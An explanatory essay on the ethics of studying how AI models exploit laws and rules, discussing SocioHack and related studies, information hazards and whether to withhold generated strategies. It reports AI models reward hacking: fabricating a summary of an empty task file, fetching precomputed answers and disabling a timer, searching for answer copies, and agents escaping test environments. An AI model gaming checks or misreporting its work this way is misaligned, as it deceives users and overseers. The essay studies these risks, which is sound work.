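# The ethics of studying how AI exploits rules: simulation, withheld strategies and limited release

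## What does it mean for an AI to exploit rules, and why can studying it do harm?

Reward hacking happens when an artificial intelligence (AI) system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Engineers have seen it for years in games and programming tests. Researchers now ask whether it extends to laws, contracts and public policies, where a high score might mean a lower tax bill or a longer monopoly. Their work can help institutions find and close gaps in their rules, but how they do it matters because anyone else who learns of a gap can exploit it. Liu, Mou and colleagues raise this problem most directly in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), for which they trained text-generating AI models on simulated regulations in a closed test environment, or sandbox, called SocioHack.

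### Reward hacking

Most current language models are trained partly with reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, and a program or grader gives it a score, called the reward. The training software then uses only this score to adjust the model, making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating*, points out that the reward "only partly specifies the objective", so training reinforces any behaviour that earns a high reward, including behaviour that defeats the reward's purpose.

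Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) describe a simple case in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They gave models a batch of small tasks, each in its own text file, and told them that a program would loosely check for an answer to every task in the right format. One file, which should have held instructions to summarise an article, was empty. A useful assistant would have reported the problem. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 registered that the file was empty, read the checking program, and wrote a summary of an article that did not exist. The summary scored well because its format was correct.

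Every model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested exploited its tasks in most of their eight settings, five of which involved no programming. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, and the trained versions exploited their tasks between 32% and 170% more often. The increase was much larger in programming tasks than elsewhere, so these figures may not carry over to law. Rates also differ widely between models. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded an exploit rate of 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and zero for Claude Opus 4.5. But a model that scores zero on one set of tasks may still exploit others. Gui tested newer models on 20 hard programming problems and found that nearly all the models searched for a copy of the answer.

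Misunderstanding probably explains why early systems exploited rules. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, had no general knowledge of what a race was for. This explanation fits recent models badly. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the research group METR, describes how OpenAI's model o3, asked to write a fast program, wrote one that fetched the answer the scoring system had already computed and disabled part of the timing. When METR then asked the model whether this plan matched the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

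### Why a regulation resembles a reward function

Liu and colleagues start by comparing regulations to reward functions. Both define measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, and often state their purpose only in part. One of their historical cases is the US Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984, under which a drug company that sues a would-be generic competitor over a patent can automatically delay the competitor's approval by 30 months. The delay is meant to give the court time to settle a genuine dispute, but any lawsuit that meets certain formal conditions triggers it. Companies found that they could list further patents, sue again and collect several delays in a row. This is a loophole in the strict sense, a gap that lets someone comply with the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Congress limited companies to a single delay per generic application in 2003.

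People and institutions also exploit rules without AI. Economists have long discussed the general pattern as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Liu and colleagues cite schools that teach to the test and banks that rearrange their assets around capital requirements. They call the AI version societal hacking, meaning reward hacking whose target is a law, policy or other institutional rule.

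METR's results give the likeness some further support. o3 reward hacked more than 43 times as often in one set of tasks as in another, and METR suggests this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function in the tasks where it cheated more. Laws are public, so a model can always read the text it has to satisfy. On the one task where METR tried it, telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. If that result carried over to law, a clearer statement of purpose at the head of a statute would do little to restrain a model trained to maximise profit under it.

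The comparison between reward hacking and exploiting laws has limits. A statute has no built-in score, so the score comes from whatever the actor wants, usually money. SocioHack reflects this by giving the model a rule and a separate scoring guide. Judges can also read a rule in light of its purpose, which a checking program cannot do, so a strategy that satisfies the text may still fail in court. And some of the best-known reward hacks are not loopholes. A model that switches off the timer is closer to a taxpayer who bribes the inspector than to one who finds a generous exemption. Societal hacking concerns strategies like using the exemption, which remain "technically compliant", in the words of Liu and colleagues.

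### Dual-use research and information hazards

Research is dual-use when its results can serve both protection and harm. Liu and colleagues call their own question "dual-use by construction", and this seems unavoidable. The same list of gaps in a tax code could help a finance ministry close them or a tax adviser exploit them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of danger an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information spreads, and four of those forms apply to loopholes. An old airline trick called hidden-city ticketing illustrates all four. A flight from A to C with a change at B sometimes costs less than a flight from A to B, so a traveller going to B buys the ticket to C and leaves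 the airport at B. Airlines have amended their conditions of carriage to stop this.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen in Bostrom's example or, in the airline case, a list of the routes and dates on which the longer ticket is cheaper this month. An idea hazard needs no such detail. Someone who hears only that a longer journey can cost less than part of it can start searching fare tables. Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. Reporting that a trained model discovers loopholes shows exactly this, so researchers spread the idea even if they withhold every strategy the model produced.

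An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. Anyone who wants to do harm must search through a vast number of possible methods, and a pointer to the best ones shortens the search. A newspaper that ranks hidden-city ticketing first among 50 ways to save on flights reveals no secret, yet more people will try it the next day. Bostrom explicitly warns against assuming that public knowledge can do no further harm. This weakens a defence that researchers in this field rely on, that a loophole in the historical record is safe to discuss.

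The template hazard is the least obvious of the four. Bostrom is referring to what people learn by imitation, such as how a rival firm organises itself or how a bad role model behaves. A traveller who films a whole hidden-city trip shows viewers how to pack, when to leave and how to behave at the gate, without giving explicit advice. In corporate law, the equivalent would be a prominent company whose structure others copy because it visibly worked.

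Secrecy has risks too. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom leaves aside how common and how serious information hazards are, and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so his typology helps a researcher notice a risk but does not settle whether to publish.

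### How an institution differs from a software product

In computer security, a "zero-day" is a software flaw that the people responsible for the product do not yet know about. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, apply the term to undiscovered flaws in law that disrupt government as soon as someone finds them and take weeks or months to correct. They say the analogy has limits. Legislators have nothing comparable to the automated tests that developers can run on software. A legal repair also often has to pass through a legislature, while software companies can send out a patch, a change that closes a known gap, very quickly.

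Loopholes also differ from software flaws in that using one may be lawful, while breaking into someone else's computer is usually a crime. The threat of prosecution therefore does little to deter a person who reads about a loophole. A software product also tends to have an identifiable maintainer, whereas one body may write a law, another administer it and a third interpret it, and the law's effect may depend on the law of a foreign country. These differences are a matter of degree, since an airline can rewrite its ticket conditions without a parliament's approval, and many computer users never install updates. But the differences are very large for constitutional rules, such as those behind the Australian dual-citizenship crisis of 2017, which Sadler and Sherburn chose as their worked example.

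Section 44(i) of the Australian Constitution, in force since 1901, bars subjects or citizens of a foreign power from parliament. In June 2017 John Cameron, a barrister in Perth, asked the New Zealand authorities to search their citizenship register for two Australian senators born there. One of them, Scott Ludlam, had never renounced his New Zealand citizenship. Cameron told the Clerk of the Senate and then Ludlam, who resigned on 14 July. Other members began to check their family histories. In October the High Court ruled on seven parliamentarians and found five ineligible, including the deputy prime minister, Barnaby Joyce. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Australian High Court finds 5 parliamentarians incapable of being elected*, the court was settling several key aspects of the clause for the first time. The government briefly lost its majority in the lower house. A further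 ruling in May 2018 led to more resignations. In all, 15 members left their seats, though most of those from the lower house won them back.

Sadler and Sherburn put the disruption at about 18 months. Counted more narrowly, from Cameron's disclosure to the last by-elections in July 2018, it lasted just over a year.

The wording disqualified people whose loyalty few had doubted. Unlike in the Hatch–Waxman loophole, nobody was obeying the wording to defeat its purpose. The case is instructive because the flaw was so hard to repair. The High Court of Australia held that only the law of the other country can determine whether a person is its citizen, and that the person's own knowledge is irrelevant. An Australian politician's eligibility could therefore depend on a New Zealand or Italian statute that no Australian body maintains.

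This was also probably not a zero-day in the strict sense, because Sadler and Sherburn require a novel discovery. Official inquiries had identified the defects in section 44 in 1981, 1988 and 1997, as George Williams, then dean of law at the University of New South Wales, noted in UNSW's *Constitutional inertia has parliament stuck in the status quo* (2018). The 1997 committee warned that 30 or more members might face disqualification. The weakness was public for decades but did little damage until one person searched a register. That looks much like Bostrom's attention hazard, and it counts against the assumption that an institution will fix a flaw once somebody has described it.

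The crisis did not lead to a repair either, and the section still has its original wording. In May 2018 *Excluded*, a report by parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters, recommended a referendum to repeal the section or to let parliament set its own rules. Within minutes the responsible minister said the government was "not inclined" to support one, as SBS News reported in *Coalition rejects call for referendum to repeal dual citizenship ban*. As a workaround, the government promised new nomination forms that would require candidates to give details of their citizenship. Its formal reply to the committee, which came six years later, only noted the recommendation and said that, "given the passage of time", a substantive response was no longer appropriate (Australian Government, 2024).

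### The choices a researcher faces

Researchers studying how AI exploits rules must first choose which rules to test. Testing a rule now in force produces the results a regulator could use soonest, but they are also the most dangerous to hold. A rule that an institution has already repaired is safer to test, and an invented rule is safer still, though less realistic. Liu and colleagues used repaired and invented rules, while Sadler and Sherburn asked lawyers to plant errors in altered copies of statutes.

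A model that files a real application or places a real trade during a test can do harm before anything is published, which is the argument for testing in a sandbox. When researchers publish, they can report only that loopholes turned up, explain how they work, or provide a playbook, meaning a strategy specific enough for someone to carry out against a real institution. More detail is more useful both to defenders and to people who might exploit the loopholes.

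The last decision is whom to tell and in what order. Security researchers usually try to warn the people who can fix a flaw before they warn the public. In the Australian case, this was impossible for the underlying defect, because only a referendum can change the constitution and so voters would have had to fix it.

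## What does a simulation protect, and what does it leave exposed?

Researchers who say they study loopholes safely in a sandbox may mean that the study doesn't act on any real institution, so nobody files a tax return, places a trade or sends a form to an agency. They may also mean that nothing the study produces would work on a real institution afterwards. A sandbox ensures the first almost by definition, but it does nothing to ensure the second, which depends on how closely the simulated rules resemble rules in force.

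In SocioHack, a model writes a strategy as plain text, and a second language model, Google's Gemini-3-flash, works out what the strategy would earn under the simulated rules. Liu and colleagues say that no output goes to any agency, platform or market. They also say that institutions have already patched the real regulations among their targets, so the model recovers only "well-known historical artefacts". The first claim is sound, but the second is wrong for some of their most prominent targets.

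Protection after a simulation ends is hard to achieve because it conflicts with the purpose of the research. A simulation helps a legislator only if its results apply to real rules, and a tax adviser could then use the same results to exploit those rules.

### Ways of building a safe target

Sadler and Sherburn use artificial loopholes to avoid handling real ones. They asked volunteer lawyers to take a statute in their own field, find a clause that much of the rest depends on, and alter it so that the change looked harmless but stopped the law from working. Each "legal puzzle" typically took a lawyer three to ten hours. In one puzzle, the lawyer changed some definitions slightly. The new definitions still fitted the ordinary meaning of the words, but conduct that most people would expect to be illegal no longer fell under the sections meant to prohibit it. The lawyers then cut the statutes,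 which often run to hundreds of pages, to the parts a reader would need to find the flaw.

Six models received the original and the altered text. They were told to act as reviewers for Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, and to report serious flaws. Another model compared their answers with the lawyer's explanation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 10%, and OpenAI's o4-mini lowest, at 1.85%.

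These scores are a rough baseline for mid-2025 models. The top score has a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points either way, so it is compatible with almost no ability. Sadler and Sherburn do not state how many puzzles they used, but the percentages fit a set of nine, which would explain the wide margins.

The low scores are consistent with the much higher rate in SocioHack, where the trained model's strategies matched 61% of the known historical patches. That model had 60 attempts at each regulation, and Liu and colleagues counted a patch as found if any attempt matched it. The model may also have remembered some of the loopholes from its earlier training, since journalists and policy writers had already described them.

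A planted flaw endangers nobody because the altered statute is not in force anywhere, but the rest of the text is real law. Each puzzle had only one correct answer, so a model that answered with a genuine flaw in the original law would have scored nothing, and its answer would have stayed in the test logs. Sadler and Sherburn accept that real legal systems could contain a very large number of such flaws, but they do not report checking the answers marked wrong for them.

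*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) moves further from real law by simulating a court. A plaintiff and a defendant take turns choosing among 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. A file of rules sets what each move costs and which other moves it temporarily blocks. The simulated judge grants motions and imposes sanctions according to set probabilities, and has a permissive and a strict version. Badhe compared four players: a short set of hand-written rules, GPT-4o choosing moves directly, a hybrid in which a simple learning program picked a tactic and GPT-4o picked a move to fit it, and an agent trained with reinforcement learning.

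The trained agent's reward at each step was

reward = 0.20 × (increase in opponent's burden) − 0.01 × (increase in own cost) − 0.01 × (increase in own burden),

with five points added at the end if the plaintiff won and five taken away if the defendant won. Badhe reports that "exploit chains" emerged from play, for example a run of moderate document requests mixed with settlement offers, each of them permissible. But this reward pays 20 times as much for burdening the opponent as it charges for the same burden on oneself. An agent trained on it is doing what its designer asked, so the result says less about hidden weaknesses in procedure than the word "emerged" suggests.

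If a settlement counts as half a win, the trained agent won 74% of its games, the hybrid 57%, GPT-4o 43% and the hand-written rules 25%. Badhe also scored every game for abuse, based on the cost and delay a player imposed, its pressure to settle weak cases, and whether it avoided sanctions. As plaintiff, the hand-written rules averaged 40, GPT-4o 16, and the trained agent and the hybrid less than 1.3 each. The hand-written rules scored highest for abuse and won least, which is not what one would expect if abuse were the strategy that learning uncovers.

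Some of the other findings are weakly supported. In ratings fitted to games among all four players, the trained agent drops to the bottom, level with the hand-written rules. The average abuse score was 24.6 under the most lenient sanctions and 25.7 under the strictest, which does not support Badhe's conclusion that stricter sanctions reliably reduce abuse.

LegalSim exposes little, mainly because it contains so little law. Badhe promises to avoid guidance specific to a jurisdiction but names Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code and a section of the federal tax code. Even so, a sequence of abstract moves does not amount to a practical guide. The same abstraction makes it unclear whether the results hold in a real court, and Badhe has not compared them with judicial data or case law.

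SocioHack uses both real and invented rules. For 32 of its 72 environments, Liu and colleagues took regulations with documented loopholes, removed the later amendments and trained the model on the earlier version. For another 20, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 write new regulations around a chosen type of loophole, and human annotators checked that the regulations contained no references to real events or institutions. The last 20 are the same invented regulations moved to settings such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, with the rewards, constraints and loopholes unchanged.

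### Patched rules that still have gaps

Hidden-city ticketing is one of the loopholes in SocioHack's airline environment. Airlines have amended their conditions to forbid it, but travellers still do it. The practice is generally not illegal, according to Fortune's *American Airlines sues travel site that enabled skiplagging* (2023). American Airlines sued Skiplagged, a website that sells such tickets, in 2023 and won $9.4 million, but Skift's *Skiplagged Ordered to Pay $9.4 Million to American Airlines* reported that these were copyright damages for the use of the airline's logo. After the verdict, the site was still selling a Washington–Philadelphia trip as part of a longer American Airlines ticket to Boston (Skift, 2024).

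In Germany, airlines usually reserve the right to charge passengers extra for skipping part of a journey, and they are enforcing this more strictly. But the Federal Court of Justice has ruled that Lufthansa may not do so if the passenger's plans changed for an understandable reason, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Spartrick mit Tücken*. Travel columns such as Financial Express' *How to book cheaper flights in 2026* still recommend hidden-city ticketing, with warnings about luggage and return flights. The airlines' patch made the practice riskier but didn't close the gap, because it changed only the ticket conditions and not how airlines set fares.

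The Texas two-step, which Liu and colleagues also list among their patched examples, matters far more. A solvent company facing mass injury claims uses a Texas law to split in two. One new company keeps most of the business, and the other takes on the claims and files for bankruptcy, which automatically freezes the lawsuits against it. Georgia-Pacific split this way in 2017. Bestwall, the new company that took on the claims, filed for bankruptcy three months later with about 64,000 asbestos claims pending, and the court extended the freeze to lawsuits against Georgia-Pacific itself. The case was still running in September 2026, according to WFAE's *The asbestos Texas two-step* (2026). Georgia-Pacific and Bestwall defend the bankruptcy as a way to resolve the claims through a central process, while a lawyer for the claimants told WFAE that all his clients in the case had died.

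US courts disagree about whether this is allowed. In 2023 the Third Circuit appeals court rejected such a bankruptcy because the company was not in financial distress. The law firm Thompson Coburn contrasts that ruling with the approach of the Fourth Circuit, which includes North Carolina. In February 2026 a divided Fourth Circuit panel held that a two-step bankruptcy is not automatically in bad faith, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC*. On 1 June the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the Bestwall case, as Archer (2026) reported in *Justices Won't Hear Challenge To 'Texas Two-Step' Ch. 11*.

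A group of senators has proposed a bill that would presume bad faith in these cases and bar courts from shielding the solvent parent company (HSF Kramer, 2026). In October, 20 states and the District of Columbia asked the Supreme Court to hear another challenge (Sullivan, 2026, *State AGs Take Aim At 'Texas Two-Step' In Brief To Justices*). A company that can file in the Fourth Circuit can still use the manoeuvre.

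Liu and colleagues also examined one environment closely, the one based on the Hatch–Waxman Act, and some of the loopholes their model found there are still open. The model first found the repeated 30-month delays that Congress ended in 2003. It then found settlements in which a drug company pays a generic competitor to stay off the market. The Supreme Court opened these to antitrust challenge in 2013, but no federal statute bans them outright. The loopholes it found later correspond to reforms that were still bills in 2026, such as limits on "product hopping", where a company moves patients to a slightly changed drug before generic competition arrives. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that the model goes beyond the historical record, and it could be useful to Congress. But drug companies can still try any strategy that only an unenacted bill would block.

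The rest of the historical set raises the same concern. After removing near-duplicates, Liu and colleagues found that 12.8% of the trained model's historical strategies matched no known patch. It is unclear from this figure how many are real loopholes. Some may be unworkable, and others may exploit old gaps missing from the researchers' list of patches. Liu and colleagues warn that novel strategies need feasibility checks, but the only check they report is an AI grader's rating, which averaged 2.8 out of 4 for the trained model's historical strategies.

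These unmatched strategies are the ones to worry about. Removing the amendments from a regulation leaves the rest of its text, much of which may still be in force. Restoring them should stop the strategies that match them but may not stop the others. The model also keeps finding loopholes after it has found the historical ones. When Liu and colleagues trained it ten times longer on the airline environment, it produced 65 distinct loopholes, compared with the ten amendments on their list.

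Much of this was avoidable. Liu and colleagues found that some of the drug-patent reforms remain unenacted by checking them against primary sources. Checking all 32 regulations the same way before training would have shown which loopholes were really closed.

### What carries over from invented rules

Liu and colleagues' results show that using invented names protects less than one might hope, even though nobody can profit from a loophole in the by-laws of a magical academy. They trained a model only on the historical regulations and tested it at several stages on the invented ones. At its best stage, it found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than a model trained directly on invented rules, which found about 52%. What it had learned therefore did not depend on the names of real institutions.

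The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of historical training, because Liu and colleagues report the best stage and because direct training did poorly on the fictional worlds. The original model, without any extra training, found 61% of the loopholes in those worlds in the same number of attempts, and historical training added at least 6 points to that. On the invented rules with realistic settings, the original model found 44%, and historical training added at least 22 points.

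The experiment also ran in one direction only, from real regulations to invented ones. For safety the opposite direction matters more: would a model that practises on magical academies get better at exploiting tax law? Liu and colleagues did not test this. It seems likely to me​—

the planted loopholes copy patterns that scholars have described in real institutions—but nobody has measured how strong the effect would be. Invented names keep usable strategies out of the results, while any skill the model gains stays in its parameters.

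Fiction also weakens a safeguard, the model's tendency to refuse. Liu and colleagues directly asked the original model to hack each set of invented rules. It refused much more often when the rules had realistic settings than when the same rules appeared in a fictional world. The fictional setting makes a written strategy useless against a real agency, but it also removes the wording that prompts the model to refuse.

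### What only a real institution can show

Simulation also limits what a study can show. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of real damage, because their simulator has to assume how an institution responds. Human annotators agreed with its interpretation of the strategies about 90% of the time, but this tests only whether it interpreted the text correctly. Institutional responses can vary. The Texas two-step, for example, can survive in one federal circuit and fail in another, but a simulation with fixed rules has to set the outcome in advance.

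Some researchers have tested real institutions instead. To find out whether AI could change people's minds in ordinary online discussion, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views and award a "delta" to a comment that shifts them. The team posted 1,783 comments over about four months and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported the team's preliminary finding that the AI was three to six times more persuasive than humans.

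The people on the Reddit forum did not know they were part of an experiment and had not consented to it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) includes the moderators' complaint that some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers answered that the study would not have been feasible if they had disclosed it, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI-written comments. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reported that the university's ethics committee had warned them the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not binding. The lead researcher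 received a formal warning, Reddit prepared legal demands, and the team decided not to publish.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the same forum. Studying a copy deceives nobody, but it cannot show whether someone in a live argument would be persuaded. They also told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first.

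In a study that did not concern AI, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested how well the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, review proposed changes. In August 2020 the researchers used false identities to submit "hypocrite commits", changes meant to slip a vulnerability past the reviewers, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. A later review found that none of the buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

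The study still made extra work for Linux developers. After more suspicious changes arrived from the university in April 2021, a senior maintainer banned its submissions, and the Linux Foundation's advisory board had to recheck 435 contributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Critics objected to the lack of outside oversight, the waste of developers' time and the risk to the kernel's security, according to Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter*. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the computer science department apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project.

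Firms that test a company's security get permission from a manager, who keeps the test secret from the staff so that they don't change their behaviour. The usual defence of deceiving reviewers is also that they behave differently when they expect a test, but the Minnesota team could still have asked a few senior kernel developers for permission, and the Zurich team could have asked the moderators. The fact that either group might have refused is a reason to ask.

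In October 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and submitted them automatically to the federal website. They made up just over half of all the comments, and people who tried to tell them from comments written by people did no better than chance. Weiss limited the harm by telling the agency about the fake comments so that it could discard them, but until then they outnumbered the human ones. He could have tested whether readers recognised the comments without submitting any, because he needed the real website only to show that it would accept them.

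For a legal loophole, the equivalent of these experiments would be to file the claim and see whether the tax office or the court accepts it. Researchers cannot find this out through simulation, and if they test it on a real institution, they are using the loophole.

### Models that write and agents that act

Researchers can easily keep a model from acting on a real institution when it can only write. SocioHack's model produces a short text, the simulator scores it, and the strategy reaches an institution only if a person takes it there. An agent with a web browser or an email account can submit a form itself, so researchers depend on the technical barriers around it. In 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments meant to contain them. If an agent trained to seek loopholes did the same, its developers would unintentionally be running a live experiment like the one in Zurich.

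Liu and colleagues did not test agents with tools. Sadler and Sherburn tested only models that could not search the internet, to reduce the risk that a model would recognise the lawyers' changes instead of reasoning about them. For agents, they suggest drafting an entirely new bill with planted flaws. This would prevent an agent from looking up the answer. But an agent with open internet access could still contact a real agency, so researchers would also have to restrict what it can reach.

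## What does withholding strategies prevent if the method is public?

Liu and colleagues withhold the strategies their model wrote wherever these could serve as "off-the-shelf playbooks" against rules now in force. They publish the 72 environments, their analysis code, the main prompts and a table of training settings. Anyone can therefore try to reproduce the missing strategies, so how much protection withholding gives depends on how hard that is.

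### What a reader would still need

The main experiments use Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and train further. In each round, the model reads a regulation, a scoring guide and a list of constraints, and writes six strategies for the simulator to score. A strategy that breaks a constraint earns nothing. Any other strategy earns half a point, or a full point if it beats the best score so far, plus up to one more point for its rank among the six. Gemini turns each successful loophole into a new constraint, so the model has to find a different one in the next round. The model gets ten rounds for each regulation, which produce 60 rollouts, or complete written strategies.

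The computing for this would probably cost tens of dollars per regulation, although someone new to the software could spend days getting it to work. The run is short because each strategy is at most 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), so all 60 together are about as long as a novel. The model's 30 billion parameters take up roughly 60 gigabytes, which requires data-centre graphics processors, but anyone can rent those by the hour. A much smaller model also does fairly well. When Liu and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and can run on a good home computer, its strategies matched 52% of the historical patches, compared with 61% for the main model.

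A reader may not need to train a model to find these strategies. Liu and colleagues also had the original model write its 60 strategies in one go, without training, and these matched 54% of the historical patches. The model rarely refused, because the prompt asks for a high score rather than a loophole. Training improved the results, but the untrained model already found most of what the trained one did.

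The simulator would take more work. It already exists for the regulations in SocioHack, but for any other rule the reader would have to write down the possible actions, their effects and a scoring guide. An AI model can do much of this too. GPT-5.1 drafted SocioHack's invented environments from only one human-written example and a prompt of a few sentences. Liu and colleagues also compiled a list of known patches for each historical regulation, but only to measure success, so someone who just wants to exploit a rule can skip that step. A carelessly built simulator would still mislead its user by giving high scores to plans that a real agency would reject.

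Legal checking is probably the largest remaining cost. Liu and colleagues call the output "adversarial hypothesis generation rather than legal advice" and say that experts must verify a loophole before anyone acts on it. A few hours of a tax lawyer's time would cost more than all the computing. Someone who obtained the withheld strategies would also have to pay for this checking, because Liu and colleagues report no expert legal review of those either. Nor does a written strategy provide the means to carry it out. A traveller needs only a credit card to exploit an airline's fares, but a drug company needs patents, a product and a litigation budget.

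Withholding raw output therefore mainly leaves a would-be abuser to do the easiest steps themselves. A short list of strategies that lawyers had tested and found workable would be far more dangerous to publish, because it would spare readers the testing, which is the hardest step.

### What the paper reveals anyway

Liu and colleagues print one strategy from the airline environment word for word. It combines several ways of exploiting how airlines set fares with advice on avoiding their penalties. A traveller could act on it, so it is close to a playbook, although it names no routes or dates and much of it is ordinary budget-travel advice. The extra harm is slight, since travel columns recommend the same central trick. Still, printing it is hard to reconcile with their statement that they report categories and mechanisms instead of ready-to-use instructions, and they give no test for deciding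 which strategies are safe to show. Their appendix also describes a few other strategies in one line each, from environments on short-term rentals, mining and small aircraft.

Liu and colleagues disclose loopholes less directly in their drug-patent case study. They identify by number the unenacted bills that would close the gaps their model found, so readers know where to look. Their instructions to human annotators likewise note that a strategy and the rule against it can "describe the same loophole from opposite sides". Identifying the bills probably helps nobody much, because they are public and drug companies' lawyers follow them closely. Disclosure would matter more if the model had found a gap that no legislator had noticed, since publishing the fix would then reveal the gap.

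### Who is delayed

Even a small obstacle can be worth having if it stops the right people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes who gains when a developer releases a powerful AI model instead of restricting access to it. The analysis is about models, so it applies to written strategies only by analogy.

Suppose the developer withholds the model and a group looks for an adequate substitute, perhaps by building one, stealing one or waiting for a competitor's release. Commey assumes that the group's chance of success over the next short interval stays the same for as long as it is looking. The acquisition rate λ (lambda) measures this chance per year, and the average wait is 1/λ years. The probability that the group has found a substitute after t years is then

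1 − e^(−λt).

If the developer releases the model, the group has it immediately and the probability is 1. Release therefore raises the probability by 1 − (1 − e^(−λt)), which is e^(−λt). If the model adds an amount q to what the group can do, the expected gain from release at time t is

gain = q × e^(−λt).

A group that can quickly find a substitute for a model gains little from its release. Commey distinguishes three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals; defenders; and opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but have almost no other way to get one.

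| Group | Rate λ per year | Average wait | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39q | 0.15q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50q | 0.25q |
| Opportunists | near 0 | very long | nearly q | nearly q |

At these rates, withholding sets defenders back more than the most capable adversaries, and it sets opportunists back most of all. But Commey chose the rates for illustration, and other values can make adversaries gain more from release than defenders. With a rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, adversaries gain 3.7 times as much as defenders after one year. The table also assumes that the model is equally useful to everyone. In Commey's baseline it is slightly more useful to adversaries, which narrows the gap in one-year gains, to about 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. Even if defenders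 gain more, release may not be better overall, because misuse by opportunists may outweigh that gain and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

For loopholes, the sophisticated adversaries would be tax advisers, corporate law firms and large companies. The defenders would include legislators' staff, small regulators and consumer groups. Publishing the SocioHack method gives all of them another route to the strategies, and in Commey's formula the rates of independent routes add up. Suppose a capable group would need three months on average to rebuild the experiment and generate its own strategies. That route would have a rate of 4 a year, raising the adversaries' total to 4.95 and the defenders' to 4.70. Releasing the original strategies would still give either group about two thirds of q after one month, but less than 0.01q after a year. Withholding them would therefore delay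 anyone able and willing to repeat the work by a few months.

Withholding strategies can do more against opportunists, people who would follow a finished plan but would never set up an experiment to find one. How much they matter depends on the rule. Few of them are in a position to abuse drug patents, but many could exploit an airline fare, a credit card sign-up bonus or an eligibility rule for a public benefit, and small abuses by many people can be expensive. Opportunists can also paste a regulation into a chatbot, so the share who would find a strategy anyway is probably well above zero.

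Loopholes also differ from models in ways that weaken the analogy. One defender with the power to change the rule can close a loophole and end everyone's gain from it. A written strategy can also reach every group at once if one person regenerates it and posts it online, and Commey's equations leave out such shared events.

The obstacle is also likely to shrink over time, because the models anyone can download keep improving. Commey cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, published in July 2026, that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Next year, a downloaded model may be able to find a strategy that only the best closed models can find today.

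### Bird flu

Biologists argued about a similar decision in 2011, after two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in Wisconsin. In November the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials.

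The board had never recommended such a restriction before, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. One member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, was uneasy about redaction but decided against releasing the full details because the work was too easy to repeat and he did not want to "put a recipe out there". CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the board was worried about an accidental release as well as bioterrorism. Redaction could reduce both risks by keeping other laboratories from making the virus, but it could not make the original laboratories safer.

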